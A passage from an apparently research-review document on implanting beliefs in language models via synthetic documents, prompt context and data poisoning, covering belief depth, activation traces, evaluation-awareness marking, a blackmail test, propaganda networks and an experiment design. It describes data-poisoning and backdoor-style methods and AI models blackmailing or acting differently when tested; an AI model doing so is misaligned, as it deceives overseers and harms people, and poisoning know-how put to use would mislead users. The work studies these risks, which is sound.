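The experimenter also found that statements with extreme readings moved the most, with a rank correlation of −0.67 between a related statement's starting probability and its change. A statement that starts at 0.95 has almost no room to rise, so this correlation may not mean that firmly held beliefs are easy to shift. Noise in the readings would also make extreme values move towards the middle, but the control statements showed no such trend, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

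### True and false statements in general

The same study checked whether SDF affected simple statements unrelated to the claims, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China" and "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games". In the original 8B model, the probe's average for true statements was 0.88 higher than its average for false ones. After SDF, the gap was 0.78 for the cake claim, 0.73 for the dwarf planet and 0.67 for the sums. It was 0.88 after finetuning on conversations about booking trips and 0.89 after finetuning on conversations with a helpful assistant.

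In a third control, finetuning on ordinary maths problems reduced the gap between true and false to 0.75, about as much as SDF did, although nobody had put false claims in the problems. This casts doubt on the experimenter's conclusion that exposure to false facts specifically weakens the separation. The maths problems and the SDF documents both cover a narrow subject in an unusual format, which might be enough to cause the change. Finetuning on synthetic documents about a single true fact would help settle whether the false content matters.

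### Real and invented things

Sutradhar and Roger tested for a more specific kind of damage, using a method devised by Nutter and colleagues. They asked a model whether something was real or fictional, began its answer with "It is", and compared the probabilities of the next word:

p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

They did this for 24 invented things and 24 real ones of the same kinds. For instance, they paired the invented mineral orrenite with olivine, and the invented Ondari River with the Irrawaddy. "Separation" is the average p(e) for the real things minus the average for the invented ones, so a perfect score is 1.

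| Model | Real things | Invented things | Separation (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 (0.848 to 0.995) |
| SDF on one claim, average of 25 models | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 (0.534 to 0.705) |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 (0.755 to 0.916) |

The SDF models had become much more willing to accept unfamiliar names as real, but they had not begun to doubt real things. The effect was smaller for famous fictional names such as Hogwarts and Gotham, where separation fell only from 0.992 to 0.925. A likely reason is that SDF documents describe nonexistent people, studies and institutions as real. A model can predict such text better if it treats any new name as real, but it has seen too much about Hogwarts to mistake it for a real place.

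The prompt-conditioned model kept more of the distinction, even though it was trained on nearly 500,000 documents and each single-claim model on only 10,000. Its training data also included ordinary conversations answered by the original model and documents about true facts. Sutradhar and Roger did not test which of these helped it keep the distinction. They did find that the conversations reduced another side effect. Without them, the model gave false answers to prompts that contained no claim at a rate of 0.56, compared with 0.10 for single-claim SDF. Higher learning rates, which change the weights more at each training step, raised the rate to as much as 0.77.

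Standard tests can miss this kind of damage. All the trained models scored about the same as the original on three common benchmarks of knowledge, science and arithmetic.

### Traces in unrelated text

Besides bringing up its subject in unrelated answers, an SDF model can carry traces of the subject in its activations when no sign of it appears in the answer. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed this with a method that needs no access to the training documents:

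1. They ran the original and the finetuned model on the same 10,000 web texts, which had nothing to do with the finetuning.
2. At the middle layer, they subtracted the original model's activations from the finetuned model's. They averaged these differences over all the texts, separately for each of the first five tokens.
3. They inserted an average difference into another prompt and recorded which words the model then predicted. For a model trained on the cake claim, these included "Culinary".
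4. They added the difference to the finetuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. The cake model, asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, produced a heading about a cake-baking method instead.

Minder and colleagues gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. Twenty of the models had gone through SDF, and the rest had gone through other kinds of narrow finetuning. GPT-5 could also ask each model five questions. It identified the general subject for 91 per cent of the models, compared with 39 per cent when it had 50 questions but no activation results. Finetuning on a broad mixture of conversations left little or no trace of this kind.

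The researchers think this happens because all the documents in an SDF corpus share a subject. If the model always shifts its activations towards cakes, it predicts each document a little better. To test this, they replaced the shifted part of the activations with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models then predicted the synthetic documents less well. The Qwen and Llama models also became better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the shift is a form of overfitting. The result for Gemma was unclear because replacing almost any part of its activations caused some harm.

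These traces are relevant to belief depth. A model may answer questions about an implanted claim just as it answers questions about ordinary facts, but its activations on an unrelated web page can reveal recent training on that subject.

### What ordinary text repairs, and its cost

Mixing unrelated web pages into the training data removes most of the trace. Minder and colleagues held the number of synthetic documents at 40,000 and added up to 80,000 web pages. Adding one web page for every ten synthetic documents made the trace much weaker. With equal numbers of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject.

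With web pages mixed in, the claim may not take hold as well. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the level of an untrained model at the lowest ratio of web pages, but agreement with the false claims fell too. Agreement fell much less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. Training on fewer synthetic documents involved a similar trade-off. The problem may be smaller in large models, since Slocum's group used an equal mixture with a 70-billion-parameter model and still implanted most of its claims.

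Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated text as possible while the model still learns the claim. Their experiments don't show whether adding web pages also preserves a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones.

### Opinions after finetuning

Shifts in opinion are harder to interpret because there is no right answer to measure them against. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) finetuned one model to prefer sports teams from the US coasts and another to prefer teams from the South, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers changed substantially, but usually in similar ways and with no clear lean to either side. The comparison shows that much of the change came from something the two trainings had in common. With only the Southern model,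 Terry could easily have attributed its new answers to the preference for Southern teams.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, trained models on liberal or conservative conversations, then tested them on direct political questions, broader questions about their outlook, and a task that measures gender bias. The study reports that the political shift shrank as the questions moved further from the training topics, but still affected the gender-bias task.

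In the same study, SDF had a narrower effect. Documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis changed the models' attitudes on directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on other tasks. The study concludes that training on stated preferences carries over to actions more readily than training on documents that present beliefs as facts.

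That conclusion needs a cleaner comparison, because the two halves of the study differed in subject as well as format. It also seems to conflict with Slocum's finding that SDF models used false claims in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. The difference may come from the tasks. Oven code needs a temperature, which the false claim supplies. A document about conditions on factory farms doesn't specify what belongs on a dinner menu, so it would affect the menu only if the model also treated those conditions as relevant to the choice of food.

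Training on documents worked better than training on instructions and replies when Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to make a model reason more compassionately about animals. They added a small number of synthetic documents during midtraining, a late stage of pretraining. The model scored 77 per cent on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, against 40 per cent for a comparable model trained on instructions and replies. The effect of the documents also survived later finetuning better, and it extended to concern for humans.

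Brazilek and Tidmarsh designed their own test, which scores what a model writes about animals, the same subject as the documents. A high score is therefore compatible with the ICML study, which did not change behaviour on more distant tasks. The model's greater concern for humans is harder to reconcile with that result, since it suggests that a moral attitude can spread from documents to a related subject.

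### Opinions after reading and debate

Text in the prompt can shift a model's opinions without any training. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them something to do, and then repeated the question with the intervening text still in the context.

In the debates, two models from different families argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma or of whether to answer a risky request. In the reading task, a model received up to 80,000 words from political books and other publications, then answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion. Geng and colleagues also measured the model's behavior by giving it a job and a set of tools, where choosing a tool implied taking a side. For example, a supporter of veganism might book a vegan restaurant. The table gives the percentage of cases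 in which the model's position changed.

| Model | Debate: stated answer | Debate: conduct | Reading: stated answer | Reading: conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |

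Changes in a model's stated answers don't predict changes in its conduct well, or vice versa. After a debate, GPT-5 changed its stated answers more often than its choice of tools, while Claude changed its choice of tools more often. When another model tried to persuade them over ten rounds, both changed their stated answers mostly in the early rounds, but their conduct kept changing as the conversation went on.

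The size of these figures partly reflects the choice of questions. For the debates about risky requests, Geng and colleagues picked cases where one model would help and the other would refuse. The main comparison also has no neutral text of the same length as a control, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the reading or debate from random variation in a model's answers.

The direction of the changes is better evidence that the texts affected the models' answers. Stated answers moved towards the political leaning of the texts, whether conservative or progressive. The conservative texts had more effect, probably because the models started out leaning progressive and had further to move.

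Geng and colleagues then tested whether particular passages were responsible. For a selection of texts and questions, they blanked out the 10 to 200 sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic. Grok 4 still changed its position in 83.3 to 90.0 per cent of cases after conservative texts. The researchers conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than its specific information on a topic. But when they gave Grok only the relevant sentences, it changed its position in 76.7 to 90.0 per cent of cases, so either part of the text was nearly enough on its own. Removing 200 sentences from a long political book also leaves much of its political content in place.

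When the models did their own research on the same subjects, their stated answers changed less than after reading. For GPT-5, the change fell from 13.5 to 1.7 per cent. This may be because the research program kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books. GPT-5's conduct still changed in 9.9 per cent of cases, about as often as after reading.

### From a description of a model to its behaviour

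A chatbot's reply is a prediction of what an AI assistant would write next. Documents about how AI assistants behave can change that prediction, just as documents about cakes change the baking temperature a model predicts. A description affects the model's behavior only if the model learns it and applies it to the assistant whose words it is producing.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* shows how much can depend on making that connection. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 documents describing an invented company, Guild AI, whose X100 models add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe someone is testing them. They then measured the percentage of answers that contained the symbol under different system prompts.

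| Material | No added prompt | Told that it is an X100 model | Also told that this is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions | 90.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 0.0 | 5.0 | 94.3 |
| WildChat, conversations with real users | 7.7 | 14.8 | 62.1 |
| An email assistant tempted to misbehave | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The original Qwen model almost never produced the symbol. The trained model often produced it on exam questions without being told it was an X100. When the prompt said the model was an X100 but was not being evaluated, the rate fell below 1 per cent on all the material in that comparison, including the exam questions. The model's use of the symbol therefore depended on both the question's format and what the prompt said about testing.

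These rates reflect both the documents and later training. After SDF, the researchers trained the model further on edited versions of its own replies, which included the symbol on benchmark questions and omitted it in ordinary conversations. They did this to stop the model from discussing the test in its reasoning, but it also trained the model to use the symbol correctly. The model must already have produced the symbol after SDF alone, because the researchers collected the replies at that stage, but the table doesn't show how often it did so across these tests.

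The model showed awareness of the rule in its responses to 26 test prompts about its behaviour. However, it almost never followed the rule as an email assistant, even when told that it was under evaluation. The researchers attribute this to the use of tools, which made the task very different from the later training material. A model can therefore correctly describe how it is supposed to behave but fail to behave that way in an unfamiliar setting. By contrast, Hu and colleagues' documents about reward hacking did change behaviour.

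### Pretraining on text about AI

Ordinary pretraining text contains a lot about AI, including film plots in which it turns on people and research papers on how it might deceive them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes a model more likely to choose the behaviour described. They compared four models that differed in the AI-related text in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 550 billion tokens.

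For two of the models, the researchers added synthetic documents that made up about 1 per cent of the text. These included news articles, research papers and science fiction in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. In one set the AI behaves well, and in the other it deceives people or seeks power. For a third model, they filtered out most discussion of AI.

The test consisted of 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful either to its developers' goals or to the AI's own. The researchers wrote synthetic documents about situations like those in the "article" questions, but none for the "textbook" questions. The table shows the percentage of situations in which each model chose the misaligned action before any training as an assistant.

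| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, even on questions they did not cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. The rise from 45 to 51 per cent took the model from a slight preference for the good action to no preference, since picking at random would score 50 per cent. Scores on the textbook questions did not rise.

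Filtering produced a clearer difference, but the filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data and removed general discussion of AI along with the negative portrayals. The lower score could come from the loss of either. The error bars cover only variation between prompt wordings. Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition, with each pretraining run taking about 20,000 hours of GPU time, so the results don't show how much two runs on the same text would differ.

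Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same assistant training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time on the article questions, compared with 34 per cent for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The model pretrained on bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

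Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so developers wouldn't have to retrain a model from scratch. Average performance on seven capability tests fell by at most 4 percentage points.

All of these figures come from choices between two written options. They measure which action the model predicts an AI assistant would take, which is closer to self-description than to behavior. A model that picks the honest option in a one-paragraph scenario might still act differently in a 20-step task with an inbox and a deadline.

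### A description and an instruction

Sutradhar and Roger's blackmail test did measure behavior over many steps. They took Qwen3.6-27B after prompt-conditioned SDF and reinforcement learning and gave it a goal that put business results ahead of ethics. The goal appeared either as an instruction in the system prompt, beginning "Your primary goal is to", or as a fact in the marked tag, beginning "Alex's primary goal is to", where Alex was the assistant the model was playing.

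The model used blackmail in 23 of 60 runs when the goal was given as an instruction, 14 of 60 when it was given as a fact about the character the model was playing, and 11 of 60 with no goal. The instruction raised the rate, but the fact made little difference. Three other goals, including one about deploying AI quickly, did not raise the rate in either form.

The training itself had a larger effect than any of the goals. The model used blackmail in 121 of 240 runs before the training and, with no added fact or goal, in 33 of 240 afterwards. This drop was a side effect of the training.

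## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

In the experiments so far, researchers put the documents in the prompt or the training data themselves. When a public chatbot repeats a false claim from the web, outsiders can't see its training data and often can't see what a search added to its prompt, so they have to infer the claim's source from citations and timing. If an answer changes a day after a page goes online, the page almost certainly reached the chatbot through search, because developers take months to train and release a model.

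By that standard, invented pages have changed chatbots' answers through search. There is much weaker evidence that anyone has changed a public chatbot's answers through its training data.

### A hot-dog contest and an eye disease

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. In Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he recalls that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. He also invented hula-hooping traffic cops, and when the interviewer searched for them, Google's AI Overview (the generated summary above its search results) brought up his site.

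The speed and the link both point to search, but the title of Schneier on Security's post about the case, *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), refers to training data. The difference affects how the problem can be fixed, because a search company can drop a page from its results but can't easily remove a claim from a model's weights.

According to Futurism, Anthropic's Claude didn't accept the story, and other chatbots sometimes noted that the page might be a joke until Germain added "this is not satire". The correction also spread through search. On 25 February a reader of the security blog posted an answer from xAI's Grok that called the article deliberately fake but still opened by naming Germain as the reigning champion.

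The route is harder to establish for bixonimania, an eye condition that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented. In early 2024 her team put out two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted without peer review). Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it.

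Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around training data. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she names Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web that many developers train on, as the starting point. She expected some kind of filter to keep the preprints out of the models. She also says that chatbots take in live information from the internet. Only a few months passed between the posts and the April answers, which is very little time to collect the pages, train a model on them and release it, so search is the likelier route for those answers. Chatbots were still bringing up the disease in 2025, and by then it could have been in the weights as well. Asking the same models with web search switched off would have helped to settle this, but neither account mentions such a test.

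The preprints also contained plain denials, including a statement that the entire paper was made up, and they thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise. The chatbots repeated the claim anyway. Similarly, models trained on documents that begin with a warning mostly still learn the contents. But the search may have returned only the blog posts or an extract without the denial, so the case doesn't show that a model read the denial and ignored it.

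The chatbot's answer also depended on how someone asked. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, it first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. It suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. When a user asked about the disease by name, only her team's pages contained an answer.

### The Pravda network

The best-known case, the Pravda network, involves far more pages. It is a group of about 150 websites that, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Because few people read them, the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, suggested that they were intended for AI, and called this "LLM grooming". The project's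 researchers describe influencing chatbots only as a "potential intent" in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, then tested whether chatbots were repeating the network's claims. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the false claims 33 per cent of the time. According to The Decoder, the test used 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously* reports that the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55 per cent of responses, debunked it in 48.22 per cent and gave no real answer in 18.22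 per cent. These percentages are consistent with 450 responses, or three from each chatbot for each story. NewsGuard did not publish results for individual chatbots.

Seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles as sources, according to the news site Nukta, so at least some of the pages arrived through search. The dates also point to search, because NewsGuard published its results on 6 March 2025, when a story from February could hardly have been in any model's weights. But the audit doesn't show that the network caused the false answers, since the network's sites copy other outlets and a chatbot could have found the same story there.

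Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, investigated when chatbots use these pages. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. They ran four separate sessions of each chatbot in each city, which gave 416 responses. Each question asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources. Only 21 responses (5 per cent) supported the false claim, and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site.

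The citations depended heavily on the question. The number of responses in the table is calculated from the design.

| Type of question | Example | Responses | Citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major media have debunked | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard's report | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | Does the Pentagon supervise 13 biological laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia? | 160 | 20 |

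Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is a "data void", a topic on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. For example, no newspaper has reported that the supposed 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia don't exist, so a search for them returns the pages that mention them. Even then, most answers that cited Pravda treated the claim as unverified or linked it to disinformation, and only four used a Pravda page to support it.

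### Grooming or data voids?

Differences in method partly explain the gap between 33 and 5 per cent. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard withheld its full list of prompts, chose obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted some responses as repeating a claim even though they had flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard did have a separate category for debunking, so the last objection is about how it decided which responses belonged there, and nobody can check that without its coding rules. The academic test was also limited, because it covered four chatbots on a single day, and requiring a yes or no may have discouraged the vague, half-accepting answers that a more open question tends to produce.

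The citation counts also can't test every version of the grooming theory. If the models had learned the network's claims in training, the chatbots would repeat them and might cite nothing. Fourteen of the 21 false answers came from Gemini, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. At most four of the false answers relied on a Pravda link. The rest might reflect training data, other websites or guessing. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out guessing.

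A data void also doesn't rule out manipulation. Riddle, an online publication, argues that the two sets of findings are compatible, because propaganda works best where reliable information is scarce. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whether or not Western media have covered it, and so doesn't seem to aim at gaps. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps even without aiming at them, and the data-void explanation is mainly about that effect rather than the network's intentions.

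Later evidence about the effect favours Alyukov's reading of the 2025 results. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), counted 37 English-language pages from the network in Common Crawl for November 2024, a few months before NewsGuard's audit. The count leaves out other languages and anything collected by companies' own crawlers, but it is hard to see how so few pages could have reshaped ten chatbots through training. A much smaller, informal retest of some of NewsGuard's prompts, published by the Australian university UTS (2025), also supports this reading. ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of the stories as false and linked to fact-checkers.

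### Propaganda in the training data

That could change for newer models. By November 2025, Common Crawl held about 40,000 English pages from the network. A typical SDF corpus has about that many documents, but they all repeat one claim, while the network's pages cover years of news.

DFRLab expects that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew models' future answers, but it could not test this. It gave a model the first sentence of an article and checked whether the model continued with the rest. This method required a large model without chat training, and the one DFRLab used, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text up to December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed.

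The method did work on older propaganda. In January 2023, the Russian state outlet RT published an article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times, and Llama reproduced it almost word for word. This is good evidence that the article was in the training data. It doesn't show that Llama would repeat the article's claim when asked about it, since a model can recite a text and still answer a question differently.

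Models don't necessarily learn the pages in the archive, either. Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation, but DFRLab couldn't get Llama to reproduce any of them. Meta may have removed them when it filtered and deduplicated its data. Some developers now exclude the Pravda network by name. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model built for European languages, lists the network's sites among the domains removed from the training text.

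Openly run state media make up a much larger body of text than these networks. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million state media articles in two large training collections drawn from Common Crawl, including 8.26 million English pages from Russian outlets. State media made up only 0.19 per cent of English pages in 2025. The proportion of those pages from outlets under government control rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The latest jump occurred mostly because independent broadcasters blocked the crawlers.

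State media can supply a large share of the pages in languages with little text online. They supplied 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian ones. This resembles a data void in the training text, with few other pages to outweigh a government's version of events.

Two experiments suggest that such text can affect a model's answers both when the model reads it while answering and when it is trained on it. Li, Haider and their co-authors had models answer questions about territorial disputes using one country's state media. The answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly with its English-language articles. They also cite a 2026 study by Waight and colleagues, which found that further pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government. The researchers supplied the articles in both experiments, so neither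 shows how much a finished chatbot has absorbed from the open web.

### Medical misinformation

The clearest evidence about small amounts of false text in training data also comes from an experiment. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced a small part of The Pile, a public training set, with medical misinformation. Changing 0.001 per cent of the tokens was enough to make models more likely to pass on medical errors.

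The false text made up only 0.001 per cent of the tokens, but it was all about medicine, so it was a much larger share of what the models learned about the topics it covered. In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, the same percentage would be 150 million tokens, more than seven times the length of a usual SDF corpus.

The altered models scored as well as unaltered ones on the public benchmarks that researchers use to evaluate medical models, so a developer who relied on those scores would have no reason to suspect a problem. A small amount of false text needn't damage a model's general medical knowledge, and a benchmark can only detect a false belief about a drug if it includes questions about that drug.

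Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. Their check caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 85.7 per cent, so about a fifth of what it flagged was harmless.

People often cite this result alongside an October 2025 finding by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute that a small, nearly constant number of documents could install a triggered behaviour in models of different sizes. DFRLab summarises this as compromising a model's "answers" and leaves out the trigger. A triggered behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue, and ordinary training text contains no information about how to respond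 to that cue. An ordinary question usually has an answer already, supported by many other documents that the new ones must outweigh. In the SDF experiments, the number of documents needed to change an answer depended on how implausible the new claim was.

### What the cases can show about repetition

The hot-dog article shows that repetition isn't always necessary. One page on a little-visited site was enough when no other page answered the question.

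The failure of a rival page hints that repetition can help. Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* published an article naming herself the winner of a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his claim had also appeared in several other places, including his BBC article, which repeated it while explaining that it was false. That would fit the finding from controlled experiments that models favour whichever value appears in more of the documents. But Germain's page was also older and had links from a major news site, either of which could have put it higher in the search results, and a single test can't separate these explanations.

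A peer-reviewed paper later cited one of the bixonimania preprints, and Osmanovic Thunström believes this made chatbots treat the disease as more real. The citation added another mention and a more credible source at the same time, so this case also can't show which of the two mattered. She doesn't report how often chatbots mentioned the disease before and after the citation.

Most of the Pravda network's copies may never reach a model, because a search puts only a few pages in the prompt. Publishing millions of articles matters mainly because it makes it more likely that one of those pages comes from the network. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, describes this happening with another Russian operation, whose stories spread across so many fringe sites that they eventually appeared in search results. This kind of repetition affects what the search finds, whereas the controlled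 experiments measured the effect of copies already in the prompt.

The training cases are no easier to interpret. Llama could recite the RT article that Common Crawl had archived 17 times, but not the pages from a site with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. Those pages came from across the whole site, so any one article may have appeared only once or twice. Or Meta may have filtered the entire site out of the training data, in which case the number of copies made no difference.

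## How should an experiment on injected documents be designed?

In the bixonimania case, the number of mentions and the credibility of the source changed together. An experiment can change one thing at a time, but each published experiment covers only part of the question. Schuster and colleagues repeated documents in the prompt, while Slocum and colleagues mostly varied documents in the training data. The two groups used different claims, models and measures, so their results are hard to compare.

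The design below uses the same claims for both routes. A first run needs only one open-weight model. Llama 3.1 8B is a reasonable choice, because Slocum's group implanted 40 claims in it at once.

### Choosing the claims

The experiment has two sets of 24 claims. The first set is about invented things, so the model has no earlier answers about them. Each claim is about a different bridge, person or company, because two claims about one bridge would tend to succeed or fail together. Each claim also has a rival answer, such as 1931 instead of 1938 for the opening of the Marrowby Bridge.

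The two answers have to be equally believable. Schuster's group changed most numbers by up to 20 per cent and exact dates by up to a year, and had a language model suggest alternatives for things like professions. They removed alternative names that had a Wikipedia article, and one of the researchers checked every alternative by hand. The documents can also support 1938 in half of the runs and 1931 in the other half, so any leftover preference for one year cancels out.

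The second set consists of false claims about six real subjects, with one claim per subject at each of four levels of plausibility. Experimenters can use Slocum's plausibility score to sort candidate claims in advance. Plausibility was confounded with topic in Slocum's set, and covering every subject at every level avoids this.

### The four factors

The first factor is the route, prompt or training. The other three apply to both routes:

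| Factor | In the prompt | In training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of supporting documents | 1, 2, 4 or 8 | 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 |
| Form of the supporting documents | Verbatim, paraphrase or varied framing | The same |
| Opposing documents | None, an equal number or twice as many | The same |

In the verbatim condition, all the supporting documents have the same text. The paraphrases reword that text but keep its content and genre. The varied documents differ in genre, tone and how they introduce the claim.

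The varied documents can be made with Sutradhar and Roger's method, which combines 18 document types with six registers, from encyclopedic to casual, and four ways of treating the claim: stating it outright, assuming it as background, mentioning it in passing or elaborating on it. This gives 432 combinations per claim. Sutradhar and Roger also varied the length, but here every document has 500 tokens, so that comparisons between forms use the same amount of text. Each document gives the year exactly once, because repeating it would give the model more to copy.

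The opposing documents give the rival year and always vary in framing, even when the supporting documents are copies of one text. The experiment can therefore set eight identical documents against eight varied ones, which directly tests whether repetition is as effective as apparent agreement. When both sides have the same number of varied documents, the model should favour neither year on average. If it does favour one, something is wrong with the set-up.

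A single document can't be more or less repetitive, so the prompt route has 30 combinations instead of 36. The largest combination has eight supporting and 16 opposing documents, so every prompt has 24 slots, and unrelated 500-token documents fill the unused ones. Without this filler, a prompt with more supporting documents would also be longer, and extra length alone can change the answer.

### The training runs

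Training a separate model for each claim in each combination would take 864 runs per set of claims. A first experiment needs only eight models for the 24 invented claims if it keeps two levels of each factor: 500 or 10,000 documents, verbatim or varied, with no opposition or equal opposition. Each model trains on all 24 claims, three in each of the eight combinations. The claims move to the next combination with each new model, so every claim is tested in all eight.

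Each model trains on 189,000 synthetic documents, or about 95 million tokens, plus the same number of ordinary web pages. Since the total is the same for every model, a difference between combinations can't be due to longer training overall. Each corpus is shuffled, so supporting and opposing documents are mixed together.

One combination trains the model on a single text 10,000 times. The SDF experiments did not include this case, which is the closest training equivalent to pasting the same leaflet into a prompt repeatedly.

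A drawback of putting many claims in one model is that SDF can make the model more willing to accept any unfamiliar name as real, which could affect its answers about all the claims. To check for this, the experiment leaves six more invented claims out of every corpus. If the trained models begin to answer confidently about those six, the training has affected more than the claims in the corpora.

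### Controls

Every comparison needs a baseline, which is the model's answer with no document. Before any training, the model already agreed with many of Slocum's false claims about events after its training data ended. The researchers had picked newsworthy true events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria. These tended to be surprising, so the false versions, in which the events never happened, seemed more plausible. Without a baseline, the model's agreement would have looked like an effect of the documents.

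A prompt with 24 unrelated documents shows how much of a change comes from extra text alone. When documents are injected through training instead, the equivalent control is a model trained on the same amount of unrelated text.

For the real claims, a further set of documents states the truth in the same formats. This control matters most for truth probes. When Slocum's group left the implanted truths out of an adversarial probe's training data, the probe more easily picked out the false claims about events before the model's cutoff. Some of what it detected was therefore probably synthetic training rather than falsehood.

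The experiment should control for the order of both the documents and the answer options. The experimenter shuffles the 24 documents ten times and also uses each shuffle in reverse, so that a document near the start of one prompt is near the end of another. Each prompt appears once with 1938 as option A and once as option B. That makes 40 prompts for each claim and combination, or 28,800 for 24 claims.

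Averaging over document orders doesn't remove the advantage that extra copies get from filling more slots. Using the same number of documents for each side largely solves this problem, because both sides then fill the same number of slots.

The last control uses the same texts in the prompt and in training. A ninth model trains only on the eight varied documents per claim from the prompt experiment, 1,250 times each. If these documents change the answer when they are in the prompt but not when the model trains on them, the difference can't come from the texts.

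It also helps to check that the model can do the task. Schuster and colleagues tested whether their models could recognise an invented newspaper as a newspaper, read a value from a single table and answer in the required format, and every model scored at least 98 per cent on each test. A result from one prompt may also not hold for another. When they repeated their main comparison with a reworded instruction, the ranking of sources stayed the same in 10 of the 13 models. With a prompt that drew less attention to sources, it stayed the same in only eight.

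### What to measure

No single measure captures everything a document might do to an answer.

| Measure | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | Log-odds of 1938 against 1931 | Refusals and third answers |
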